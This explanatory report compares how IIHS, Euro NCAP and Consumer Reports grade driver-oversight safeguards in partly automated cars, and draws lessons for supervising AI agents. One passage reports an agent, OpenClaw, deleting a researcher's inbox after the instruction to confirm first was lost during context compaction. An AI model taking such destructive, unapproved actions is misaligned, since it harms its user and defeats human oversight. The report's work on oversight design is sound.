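# Rating the human-oversight safeguards of AI agents: lessons from partly automated cars

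## Why do partly automated cars and AI agents need a person watching?

Many new cars can steer themselves along a motorway and keep their distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. Similarly, an AI agent can sort a mailbox or book a flight with little help, but the person who started it still has to catch its mistakes. Designers of both add oversight safeguards, which are features that help or force a person to supervise, or that limit the harm when the person does not. Independent bodies test the safeguards in cars and publish grades, but there is no established rating of this kind for AI agents.

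### Partial driving automation

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Engineers also call it Level 2, after a scale of driving automation from the standards body SAE International. It combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car behind slower traffic. Lane centering continuously adjusts the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

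For example, a driver might join a motorway, set the speed to 110 km/h and switch the system on. The car follows a long bend, drops back behind a lorry and speeds up again once the lorry moves over. The driver may not need to intervene for twenty minutes. But the driver is still responsible for avoiding a van that has broken down in the lane ahead, because the system may not react to it.

Stopped vehicles are a known weak point of partly automated cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined two fatal collisions with them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it would not slow for any vehicle that the sensors had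 never detected moving. At such speeds and distances the sensors can register a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking in fast traffic. Ford also told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to respond in conditions like those of the two crashes.

One of the cars, a Ford, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, on a February night in 2024. The Honda's driver died. A car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time. The Ford's records show that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. According to its cabin camera data, the driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds and at the infotainment screen for the other four.

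The technology is common. In an industry study cited by the NTSB, 54% of 2023 models had lane centering and 68% had adaptive cruise control. The study covered carmakers that account for 80% of the US passenger fleet, but did not include Tesla.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by acting in software, such as browsing, editing files or sending messages. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used products and chose four working criteria over a definition. An agent had to operate with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in its environment, and cope with loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. In practice that meant write access to a computer and at least three tool calls in a row without help.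 (A tool call is a request from the model to another program, for example to search a mailbox.)

Write access also makes an agent riskier than a chatbot. A chatbot usually does harm when somebody acts on its answer, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

Suppose an office worker tells an agent to tidy a mailbox of several thousand messages. The agent files invoices, deletes old newsletters and answers a few routine requests. Nearly all of this work is tedious and harmless. But the same access would let it delete the only copy of a contract, or send a client a reply that nobody has read.

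Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She had used the instruction in a trial on a small "toy" list of emails, but her full inbox was too large for it to work. *Incident 1542* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, adds Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long working record so that the model can continue the task. Details can be lost in this step. The account is hers alone, but the fault she describes is plausible.

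How closely the user has to watch depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues use a scale with five roles for the user, from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The AI Agent Index website puts browser agents, which click through web pages by themselves, at the top two levels, where users approve or observe and do little of the work.

### Why people watch automation badly

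The person remains responsible for the car or the mailbox even when automation does most of the work. Ford's manual tells owners, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Responsibility is less settled with agents. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who complains of "accountability laundering", meaning that companies blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. Yue, however, blamed herself for a "rookie mistake".

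The NTSB describes the driver's main role under partial automation as that of an "automation monitor", and people are not good at that job. One reason, which psychologists have known for decades, is that people get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews this research on vigilance.

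Automation adds a difficulty of its own, and *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence for it. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those the participants caught. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

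After about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer failures than people monitoring automation with changing reliability. The paper called this complacency. Some of the constant automation was consistently poor, so the popular summary, that people watch reliable machines badly, goes slightly beyond what this experiment showed. Other work supports that summary better. According to the same review of vigilance research, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Trusting automation more than its performance warrants, and so supervising it too little, is called overreliance.

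When monitoring was their only task, participants in the 1993 study caught failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of the automation's reliability. This suggests that a driver who did nothing but watch the road might do well, at least for half an hour. But the NTSB cites numerous studies in which people were more likely to take up other activities, such as handling a phone, under partial automation than when driving manually. The result is even less reassuring for agents, since people usually hand over a mailbox to get on with something else. Applying it to agents is also an inference, because the participants were working in a simulated cockpit, not supervising an AI agent in an office.

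A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with an imperfect automated aid. This bias leads people to overlook problems the aid has missed and to act on its wrong advice. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2022) announced its plan to rate safeguards, IIHS scientist Alexandra Mueller said that even drivers who understand the limits of partial automation find their minds wandering. If instructions achieve so little, the design of the system has to do more.

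### Three kinds of safeguard

The first kind is attention monitoring, which checks for signs that the person is still supervising. In a car, this is called driver monitoring, and it senses whether the driver's eyes, head and hands are positioned for safe supervision. The Fords that the NTSB investigated had a camera on the steering column that tracked gaze and head position. If the driver looked away from the road for five seconds, the car gave an attention reminder, an alert to look back. Similarly, an agent working through a mailbox could pause whenever its owner switched to another window.

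IIHS acknowledges that no technology can tell whether a driver's mind is on the road, so all such monitoring relies on outward signs, which can mislead. In San Antonio the driver glanced up three times in the last five seconds, never for longer than 0.4 seconds. Each glance was too short for him to take in the stopped Honda, but it restarted the countdown to the next alert.

Scope restriction limits where a system may operate or what it may do, and the system itself enforces the limit. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways with dedicated entrance and exit ramps. The NTSB counted this in Ford's favour because it does not depend on drivers obeying a rule. The office worker's agent could have an account that lets it read and file messages but not delete or send them. Yue's instruction to confirm before acting was weaker because it was a sentence in the agent's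 working text, and once that sentence was gone, nothing else stopped the agent from acting without confirmation.

Escalation is what a system does when supervision is missing or a decision exceeds its authority. In the IIHS tests, a driver in a Lexus with the Teammate system deliberately looked away from the road and held a foam block in both hands. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that the car gave audible and visual warnings after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after sixteen. IIHS also wants drivers who ignore every alert to be locked out of the automation for the rest of the drive. The mailbox agent might escalate with an approval prompt, asking the owner to allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. If the owner didn't answer, the agent would leave the messages where they were.

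### Ratings and regulations

Three organisations do most of the grading described here. IIHS is an American nonprofit that three insurance associations founded in 1959 (IIHS, *Who we are*). More than 100 insurers fund it, and by IIHS's count they write 94% of US private car liability premiums (IIHS, *Membership*). Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, is a nonprofit funded by its members and European governments (What Car?, *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*). Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, buys the cars it tests. It takes points from models that combine adaptive cruise control with lane centering but lack effective driver monitoring (Consumer Reports, *What Goes Into CR's Overall Score for Cars*).

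Third-party ratings are grades published by a body independent of the maker, based on stated criteria. A regulation, by contrast, sets requirements a product must meet to be sold. Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to include systems that warn distracted drivers, and the requirement extends to all new cars from July 2026. The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring as of March 2026, when the NTSB called the need for one urgent.

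A rating has no such force. Carmakers do not have to submit their cars to Euro NCAP's tests, though What Car? says around 90% of models are tested. Euro NCAP explains that a car with zero stars meets the legal standards and can still be sold, but lacks critical modern safety technology. In 2024, IIHS graded its first 14 partial automation systems and rated 11 of them poor. It named every maker but imposed no other penalty.

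Publicity can still have a strong effect. Euro NCAP argues that informed buyers bring safety features to market faster than regulation would alone, and its own requirements generally go beyond the law. IIHS says manufacturers design cars with its tests in mind because they know buyers look up the results. In its first crash test, introduced in 1995, about half of the vehicles were at first rated marginal or poor, but virtually all have earned a good rating since the 2013 model year. This is the institute's account of its own success, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from whatever else improved cars over those years.

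Automatic emergency braking shows how much sooner ratings can begin than regulation. IIHS began rating front-crash prevention systems in 2013. The US government issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles in 2024, and most vehicles have until September 2029 to comply. That deadline is about sixteen years after the first ratings, but the rule will also bind carmakers that were willing to accept a poor rating.

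## How does the US insurers' institute grade a car's safeguards?

IIHS engineers test a car's safeguards by misusing the car. They cover its cabin camera, look away from the road, ignore its alerts and unfasten the seat belt, and they record how the automation responds. The test instructions, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), sort the results into seven categories. A system gets a grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each category. Every grade below good adds demerits, and the total determines the overall grade.

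In 2018 a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, hit a highway divider in Mountain View, California. The driver, who had been playing a game on his phone, died. The NTSB called for driver-monitoring standards, and IIHS researchers drew up design guidelines. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* presents these guidelines as a step towards such standards. IIHS announced the ratings in January 2022 and expected to publish the first ones that year, but they did not appear until March 2024.

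IIHS grades only the safeguards, not how well a car's cameras and radar identify obstacles. A system's failure to react to a stopped vehicle, as in the two fatal Ford crashes, therefore does not affect its grade.

### How the engineers run the tests

The engineers install the newest software and drive in daylight and good weather, on flat, straight roads with clear lane markings. They drive at the posted speed limit, or at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a test track. When a test requires the driver to look away, a colleague in the passenger seat watches the traffic. The driver says each action aloud, which helps the engineers time the car's responses from the recordings.

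Nearly every test has three runs, and before most of them the driver gets out, locks the car, gets back in and restarts it. Only the worst run counts, so a safeguard that works nine times in ten has about a 73% chance of passing all three, if the runs are independent. But three runs are unlikely to expose a fault that appears once in a hundred drives.

Some cars offer more than one form of partial automation, for example a hands-free mode for certain highways and a hands-on mode for other roads. IIHS grades each separately, so its first 14 grades covered nine car models.

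### Driver monitoring

The driver covers the cabin camera with black foil while the car is parked, then gets up to speed and tries at least three times in 30 seconds to switch on the automation. The automation must either stay off or give an alert within five seconds of coming on. In another version of the test, the driver covers the camera while the automation is running, and the alert must come within ten seconds.

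Next, the driver hides their face with cheesecloth draped over a baseball cap. The cloth is thin enough to see the road through. Again, one version starts with the automation off and one with it on, and the time limits are the same.

The remaining tests imitate a distracted driver. In one version, the driver keeps their head up and both hands on the wheel but looks down at the centre of the steering wheel. In the other, they lower their head as well. Comparing the two shows whether a system tracks the driver's eyes or only the tilt of their head. In both versions, the car has 15 seconds to alert the driver.

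To test whether the car detects when the driver's hands are busy, the driver keeps looking ahead but picks up a foam block about the size of a smartphone and holds it in both hands in front of the wheel, without touching the wheel. The car again has 15 seconds to detect this. Hands-free systems have to pass this test too, because IIHS requires drivers to keep their hands ready to grab the wheel even when they don't have to rest them on it.

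Cars that sense hands through the steering wheel get a further test. Some of them measure the slight turning force of a hand on the rim, which a hanging weight can imitate. The driver therefore straps an ankle weight of up to five pounds (2.3 kg) to one side of the wheel, picks up the foam block and waits to see whether the car registers the weight as a hand.

IIHS then counts how many of the driver's eyes, head and hands the system monitors. Monitoring all three earns a grade of good, two acceptable, one marginal and none poor. A system that does not monitor the driver at all gets a poor grade overall, whatever its other results.

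To get credit for tracking the driver's eyes and head, a system must also pass both versions of the covered-camera test and at least one version of the hidden-face test. IIHS found that BMW's system did not react when the driver covered the lens or their face, so it could get no credit for eyes or head. It got a marginal grade because it detected when the driver's hands left the wheel. The Mercedes-Benz system, which has no driver-facing camera, got the same grade for the same reason.

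None of the 14 systems earned a good grade for driver monitoring. Ford's two systems came closest. They immediately alerted drivers who covered the camera or their own face, but did not detect when drivers were holding a block.

### The timed escalation test

In the timed test, the driver looks down at the centre of the wheel, holds the foam block in both hands and ignores everything the car does. The engineers measure how quickly the alerts begin and how far they escalate.

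To earn a good grade for attention reminders, the car must alert the driver in two modes within 10 seconds. A mode is a way of reaching the driver, such as a message on the instrument panel, a chime, a vibration, a tug on the seat belt or a pulse of the brakes. By 20 seconds the car must add a third mode or begin an emergency slowdown. IIHS asks for several modes because drivers are more likely to notice an alert that uses more than one.

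For an acceptable grade, a system must give the two-mode alert within 15 seconds and take the next step within 30. If the two-mode alert comes in time but nothing more has happened by 30 seconds, the grade is marginal. If there is no two-mode alert within 15 seconds, the grade is poor, and seven of the 14 systems failed to give one in time. Lexus Teammate gave its alerts after four seconds and slowed the car after 16, which comfortably earned a good grade. Nissan's hands-on system gave its first alerts after about six seconds but added a third mode, pulsing the brakes, only at around 21 seconds, about a second too late for a good grade.

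Even under the strictest of these limits, 10 seconds, a car at 70 mph (113 km/h) travels about 310 metres unsupervised.

The test also simplifies inattention by having the driver look down without ever glancing up. Real drivers glance up, as the one in San Antonio did. Short glances restart BlueCruise's countdown, but the test cannot detect this, so BlueCruise still earned a good grade for attention reminders.

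If the driver keeps ignoring the alerts, the car should treat the situation as an emergency. IIHS looks for three measures:

- The car begins to slow down within 35 seconds of the driver's first lapse, and goes on to stop or to crawl at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h).
- It sends a call for help to the emergency services or to a help centre.
- It locks the driver out of the automation until they have switched the car off and on again.

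The lockout may begin only after the driver has taken back control. Until then the car must keep steering and controlling its speed, which matters if the driver has fallen ill.

A system with all three measures earns a good grade in this category. Two measures earn an acceptable grade, one earns a marginal grade, and none earns a poor grade. Only General Motors' Super Cruise had all three. Both Genesis systems and the more basic of the two Lexus systems took no emergency action.

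### Lane changes, restarts and shared steering

Three smaller categories concern the driver's part in the driving. IIHS argues that physical involvement helps to prevent drivers from disengaging mentally.

A car may change lanes by itself only if the driver starts or confirms the manoeuvre with a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, using the turn signal or glancing over the shoulder. Super Cruise and the beta version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that IIHS graded were the only systems that would change lanes without input from the driver.

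The restart tests deal with stop-and-go traffic, where adaptive cruise control can stop behind another car and then move off again without the driver. Engineers use a lead car to bring the test car to a stop. In one test, the lead car pulls away after two minutes, and the test car must wait for the driver to act. In the other, the driver looks down, the lead car pulls away after at least ten seconds, and the test car must stay where it is. IIHS gives more credit for the second test. A system that passes only that one is rated acceptable, while a system that passes only the two-minute test is rated marginal. Both Tesla systems and the BMW system failed both tests.

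To test shared steering, the driver steers the car towards one side of its lane, as if to avoid a pothole, holds it there for at least five seconds and lets go. Lane centering should stay on throughout. A system that pauses and returns within three seconds gets an acceptable grade if it clearly tells the driver about the change, and a marginal one otherwise. A system that switches off altogether gets a poor grade, because IIHS fears that drivers will stop touching the wheel if each correction turns off the automation. Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems switched off.

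### Seat belts and emergency braking

The last category concerns ordinary safety features, and it carries the most weight. IIHS runs six tests:

- The automation must not switch on while the driver is unbelted.
- If the driver unbuckles during the drive, the attention reminders must start immediately.
- The automation must not run with automatic emergency braking off. It has to refuse to start or turn the braking back on.
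- The driver must not be able to switch off emergency braking while the automation is running.
- The automation must not start with the lane departure system off, unless it turns that system back on. This system warns a driver who is drifting out of the lane or steers the car back.
- The driver must not be able to switch off the lane departure system during automated driving.

A system that passes six tests is graded good, five acceptable, four marginal, and fewer than four poor. The Genesis systems failed all six tests. Volvo's Pilot Assist would run with lane departure prevention off, and it shut down without an alert when the driver unbuckled. IIHS considers a silent shutdown dangerous because drivers may not realise they need to take full control again.

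### From grades to demerits

IIHS converts the seven grades into demerits as follows.

| Category | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Driver monitoring | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention reminders | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Emergency escalation | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Shared steering | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Automatic restart | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Automated lane change | 5 | – | – | 0 |
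| **Total for overall grade** | **above 49** | **30–49** | **10–29** | **0–9** |

A poor grade for safety features adds 50 demerits, which makes the overall grade poor even if the system is otherwise perfect. A poor grade for driver monitoring, attention reminders or emergency escalation adds 30 and limits the overall grade to marginal at best. To get a good overall grade, a system needs a good grade for safety features and for at least two of those three.

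The categories on lane changes, restarts and shared steering have much less influence. A system that failed all three would get 20 demerits and could still be rated acceptable. One that changed lanes on its own would get just five and could still be rated good. This seems to conflict with IIHS's public list of requirements for a good rating, under which the driver must start or confirm every automated lane change.

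### The first results

IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The demerits below are unofficial. They come from applying the demerit table to the category grades IIHS published, and all 14 totals agree with the published overall grades. The third column leaves out the safety features category to show how much it affects the results.

| System | Demerits | Without safety features | Published grade |
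|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 21 | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | 45 | 35 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | 46 | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 50 | 50 | Poor |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | 65 | 55 | Poor |
| Ford Adaptive Cruise Control with Lane Centering | 70 | 20 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | 73 | 23 | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Distronic with Active Steering | 100 | 50 | Poor |
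| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | 110 | 60 | Poor |
| Lexus Dynamic Radar Cruise Control with Lane Tracing | 120 | 90 | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | 125 | 75 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | 130 | 80 | Poor |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control with Lane Following | 140 | 90 | Poor |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | 143 | 93 | Poor |

Teammate's 21 demerits consist of 15 for marginal driver monitoring, 5 for lacking one emergency measure and 1 for the restart tests.

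Super Cruise was poor in three categories and ProPILOT Assist 2.0 in only one, yet Super Cruise has the better overall grade. Both lost 30 points for driver monitoring, but Super Cruise's other failures were in categories that carry less weight. It lost another 5 points for lane changes, 10 for steering and 1 for restarts, for a total of 46. ProPILOT Assist 2.0 lost another 15 for emergency escalation and 5 for attention reminders, for a total of 50, which is one point too many for a marginal grade. It would have been graded marginal if it had done one grade better in any of these three categories.

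BlueCruise has 73 demerits, 50 of them for safety features. The other 23 are 5 for driver monitoring, 15 for emergency escalation and 3 for restarts. Without the safety features category, it would be rated acceptable, almost level with Teammate. A buyer who saw only its "poor" rating might assume that BlueCruise monitors drivers badly, but it and Ford's other system shared the best driver monitoring grade in the group.

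IIHS heavily penalizes partial automation that can run while emergency braking is off, because emergency braking, unlike partial automation, has a proven benefit. Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance* that forward collision warning combined with automatic braking halves rear-end crashes, whereas IIHS found no reduction in crashes from adding partial automation to cars that already had such features.

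However, most drivers leave the protection on. Mueller cites observations of more than 2,000 vehicles arriving at dealerships in 2023, 93% of which had emergency braking on. Among vehicles with both lane departure warning and prevention, 87% had at least the warning on. For a driver who wears a belt and never touches these settings, BlueCruise's 50 points concern a misuse that will not happen. The points matter much more for the minority who switch these features off, but the published grade is the same for both kinds of driver.

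The ranking also depends on the weights. If all seven categories count equally, with no points for good, one for acceptable, two for marginal and three for poor, Teammate still comes first. But Super Cruise drops from third to joint seventh, behind both Ford systems and the Mercedes-Benz, and Tesla Full Self-Driving falls from ninth to last.

The overall pattern of grades depends less on the weights. If the institute left safety features out of its ratings, only the two Ford systems would get a better grade, and nine of the 14 systems would still be rated poor.

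David Harkey, the president of IIHS, was somewhat encouraged by the results because at least one system performed well in each category. For driver monitoring, this is true only if Ford's "acceptable" grades count as performing well. Still, a car that combined the best result from each category would have just five demerits and a "good" overall grade, using only technology already on sale. Harkey added that some of the fixes might need only a software update.

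### What IIHS takes on the carmaker's word

IIHS does not test everything it grades. After the timed test, it asks the manufacturer whether the car calls for help and whether it locks the driver out, and how. It grades lane changes without a driving test, using the owner's manual, information from the manufacturer or both.

The institute needs more help from manufacturers with systems that work only on certain mapped roads, such as BlueCruise. For these, the manufacturer also has to verify the results of the timed test, both restart tests and both seat-belt tests. The belt tests take place on a closed course, where a system limited to mapped highways would presumably not switch on.

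These answers can change an overall grade. Teammate got credit for two emergency measures. The engineers saw it slow down, so the other must have been the emergency call or the lockout. Without credit for that second measure, Teammate would have had 31 demerits and a marginal grade. Super Cruise got credit for all three measures. With credit for the slowdown alone, its total would have risen from 46 demerits to 61, a poor grade. Teammate's grade, the only acceptable one in the group, therefore depends on a feature that the protocol did not require IIHS to see working, though this is no reason to doubt either company.

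### The scheme since 2024

Each grade applies to a particular model with the software it had when tested. The institute tested Tesla's two systems, for instance, on software from before a December 2023 recall. Harkey expected rapid improvement, but in January 2026 the ratings page still listed only the original 14 systems.

The protocol has not changed either. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* still listed the March 2024 version as current in February 2026, and the drafts in IIHS's *Future test programs and supplemental information* that June included no revision. However, the public list of requirements now includes a rule that drivers must not be able to use the automation above 80 mph (129 km/h), and the 2024 protocol has no test for this.

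The safeguard grades also don't count towards Top Safety Pick and Top Safety Pick+, the awards that IIHS gives to whole cars. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), the awards depend on crash tests, headlights and front crash prevention. IIHS gave the 2026–27 Tesla Model Y the higher award in September 2026 without considering a grade for its partial automation. A carmaker can therefore ignore the safeguard ratings and still advertise an IIHS award. That may change, since IIHS (2025) plans to add driver attention systems to the Top Safety Pick+ criteria by 2030. Systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit will come first, with ratings due in 2027.

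## How do other raters grade the same systems, and do they agree?

Euro NCAP and Consumer Reports also grade partial driving automation. Unlike IIHS, both give credit for how well a car steers and controls its speed. They also weigh the safeguards differently, so a system can do well with one rater and badly with another. Consumer Reports ranked Ford's BlueCruise first among 17 systems in October 2023, and IIHS rated it poor five months later.

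### Euro NCAP's balance principle

Euro NCAP has graded these systems since 2018, and its current rules are in the *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). A car can earn up to 100 points for Assistance Competence, which covers normal driving, and up to 100 for Safety Backup, which covers what happens when something goes wrong.

Assistance Competence depends on two scores out of 100. Vehicle Assistance measures how well the car keeps to speed limits, responds to traffic and steers. Driver Engagement measures how well the design keeps the driver involved. Only the lower score counts. Euro NCAP calls this the balance principle, meaning that the more a car assists, the more it must engage the driver.

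A car that scores 90 for Vehicle Assistance but only 60 for Driver Engagement gets an Assistance Competence score of 60. Perfect steering and speed control would not raise that score, but raising Driver Engagement to 90 would add 30 points.

Driver Engagement has four parts, each worth 25 points:

- Consumer information covers advertising, instructions and the system's name. A name containing "assist" earns ten points, a name containing a word such as "auto" or "pilot" earns none, and any other name earns five. By this rule BlueCruise would get five points and Autopilot none.
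- System status covers the display, which should show at all times how much of the driving the car is doing.
- Driver monitoring covers distraction and whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Sensors that measure only turning force, the kind a hanging weight can fool, earn nothing.
- Driving collaboration covers shared steering. Testers steer around an imaginary pothole and measure how strongly the car resists. Lane centering has to stay on throughout.

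Half of the Safety Backup points are for avoiding collisions. Another quarter are for handling blocked sensors. Testers cover each sensor in turn, for example with radar-absorbing material, and check that the automation either won't start or switches itself off. The last quarter are for handling a driver who falls asleep or stops responding. The car must slow to a stop or a crawl, and it earns extra points for moving to a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

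Euro NCAP also tests how cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, which IIHS leaves out of its safeguard grades. According to the NTSB, these tests go up to 130 km/h (81 mph). But the test of approaching a stopped car on a straight road is worth only three of the 100 Vehicle Assistance points.

The total out of 200 determines the grade:

| Grade | Points needed |
|---|---|
| Very Good | 160 |
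| Good | 140 |
| Moderate | 120 |
| Entry | 100 |

These grade names are milder than IIHS's. A car with barely half the points is graded "Entry", which sounds more like a basic model than a failure.

The balance principle applies only within Assistance Competence, so a strong Safety Backup can still make up for weak engagement. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* includes unbalanced cars with a good safety backup in its description of the Moderate grade. Under the thresholds, a car with 50 points for engagement and 90 for backup would even qualify for Good.

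A car could also earn a Very Good grade without tracking the driver's eyes. It could still get 80 points for Driver Engagement and 90 for Safety Backup, which is enough for that grade if it also scores at least 80 for Vehicle Assistance. This gap is mostly theoretical in Europe, where the law now requires new cars to monitor the driver's gaze.

Such a car would also lose points in its star rating. Euro NCAP publishes its assisted driving grades separately from its stars, but the 2026 rules link them. A car that offers partial automation gets no driver monitoring points in its star rating unless it earns at least half the points in each of driver monitoring and driving collaboration. A system that switches off whenever the driver steers can earn at most five of the 25 collaboration points, so it would miss this minimum. IIHS found that Super Cruise and both Tesla systems behaved this way,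 but its penalty for it was only ten demerits.

### Repeated glances and phone use

IIHS tests attention reminders with one continuous look away from the road. Euro NCAP recognises three patterns of distraction, which Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines as follows:

- A long distraction is a single look away from the road that lasts three to four seconds.
- A short distraction is a series of glances away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. It ends when the driver looks at the road for long enough to take in the situation. The NTSB, citing the 2025 version of the protocol, gives this as two seconds.
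- Phone use means repeated glances at a phone. The basic test includes a phone in the driver's lap. The advanced test includes one held near the top of the steering wheel, almost in line with the road.

Once the car classifies the driver as distracted, it must immediately give a visual warning and a sound or vibration. During partial automation, Euro NCAP lets carmakers extend the limit for long looks away from the road from three seconds to 4.5, but the three-second limit must still apply in at least one situation where attention is critical, such as complex traffic.

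Even the extended limit is much shorter than the ten seconds that IIHS allows for a good grade. BlueCruise gives its first alert after five seconds, which is fast enough for IIHS but slightly too slow for Euro NCAP.

The rule on short distractions matters more, because drivers rarely stare at one spot for ten seconds. A driver who looks at a screen for 1.5 seconds, glances up for half a second and looks down again might never trigger a timer that restarts with every glance at the road. Under Euro NCAP's rule, the total time spent looking away would reach 10 seconds about 13 seconds after the driver first looked down. The NTSB estimates that the driver in the San Antonio crash looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

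But Euro NCAP gives short distractions only six of its 200 points, and a carmaker whose system misses this pattern can recover four of them with a lockout that disables the automation for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. At IIHS, a poor grade for attention reminders rules out any overall grade above marginal. IIHS therefore has the stronger penalty, although Euro NCAP has the better definition of distraction.

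The two organisations also gather evidence differently. IIHS engineers perform most of the monitoring tests themselves. Euro NCAP asks the carmaker for a dossier with a predicted score, and a laboratory spot-checks the claims. The dossier has to show that monitoring works for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, in darkness and with face masks. A few test drives could not establish this, but using a dossier means that Euro NCAP relies more on the carmaker's evidence.

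### Consumer Reports' ranking

The most recent full ranking from Consumer Reports appears to be the one in Consumer Reports' *Ford’s BlueCruise Remains CR’s Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System*. An article with the same scores, Autoblog's *Ford BlueCruise tops Consumer Reports tests of advanced driver assist systems* (2023), dates it to October 2023. Testers drove each car on a track in Connecticut and on a 50-mile (80 km) loop of public roads, in late 2022 or the summer of 2023. They carried out 40 tests per system and gave marks out of ten in five categories:

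- Capabilities and performance: how well the car stays in the centre of its lane and how smoothly it adjusts its speed behind other cars.
- Keeping the driver engaged: whether a camera checks that the driver is watching the road, and whether the driver can steer without switching off lane centering.
- Ease of use: how simple the controls are and how clear the displays are.
- Clear when safe to use: whether the car makes clear, or enforces, where the driver should use the system.
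- Unresponsive driver: how soon the first audible warning comes and what the car does if the driver ignores it.

BlueCruise came first with 84 points out of 100, ahead of Super Cruise with 75 and Mercedes-Benz Driver Assistance with 72. Tesla Autopilot was eighth with 61, and the original Hyundai, Kia and Genesis Highway Driving Assist was last with 47.

Consumer Reports does not give the category weights alongside the ranking, but the scores allow an estimate. Capabilities seem to count for about 45% of the total, keeping the driver engaged for about 25%, and the other three categories for about 10% each. These weights reproduce all 17 totals to within 2.5 points, though rounding in the category scores prevents an exact estimate.

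This lets good driving by the car make up for weak engagement, which the balance principle is meant to prevent. Mercedes-Benz came third with ten out of ten for capabilities but only five for engagement. If Consumer Reports capped the capabilities mark at the engagement mark, as Euro NCAP would, the ten would count as five. Jaguar Land Rover, which got six for capabilities and five for engagement, would also get five for capabilities, although testers found that its system sometimes let the car leave its lane on city streets.

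Only BlueCruise and Super Cruise got more than six for engagement. Both use an infrared camera that tracks where the driver is looking. Most of the other systems checked for hands on the wheel, and some were slow to detect when there were none. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla cars drove for about 30 seconds before giving an audible alert. Highway Driving Assist 2, the newer system from Hyundai, Kia and Genesis, allowed two minutes and 15 seconds and got one out of ten in the unresponsive driver category.

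Consumer Reports also counts driver monitoring in its overall scores for whole cars. According to its *Driver Monitoring Systems by Ford and GM*, the organisation decided in 2022 to add two points for adequate monitoring. From the 2024 model year, it planned to deduct two points from cars with partial automation but no adequate monitoring, rising to four points for 2026 models. The overall score also includes IIHS results, such as those for front crash prevention, so the two organisations' verdicts on a whole car are not fully independent.

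### Where the grades differ

The NTSB noted in 2026 that IIHS and Consumer Reports had assessed some of the same vehicles differently. The table compares three well-known systems, and its demerit totals are unofficial.

| System | Rater | Version or date tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | IIHS | Results from March 2024 | Poor (73 demerits, 7th of 14) |
| | Consumer Reports | 2022–23 | 84 out of 100 (1st of 17) |
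| GM Super Cruise | IIHS | Results from March 2024 | Marginal (46 demerits, 3rd of 14) |
| | Consumer Reports | 2022–23 | 75 out of 100 (2nd of 17) |
| Tesla Autopilot | IIHS | Software from before the December 2023 recall | Poor (130 demerits, 12th of 14) |
| | Consumer Reports | 2022–23 | 61 out of 100 (8th of 17) |
| | Euro NCAP | Model 3, 2020 | Moderate |

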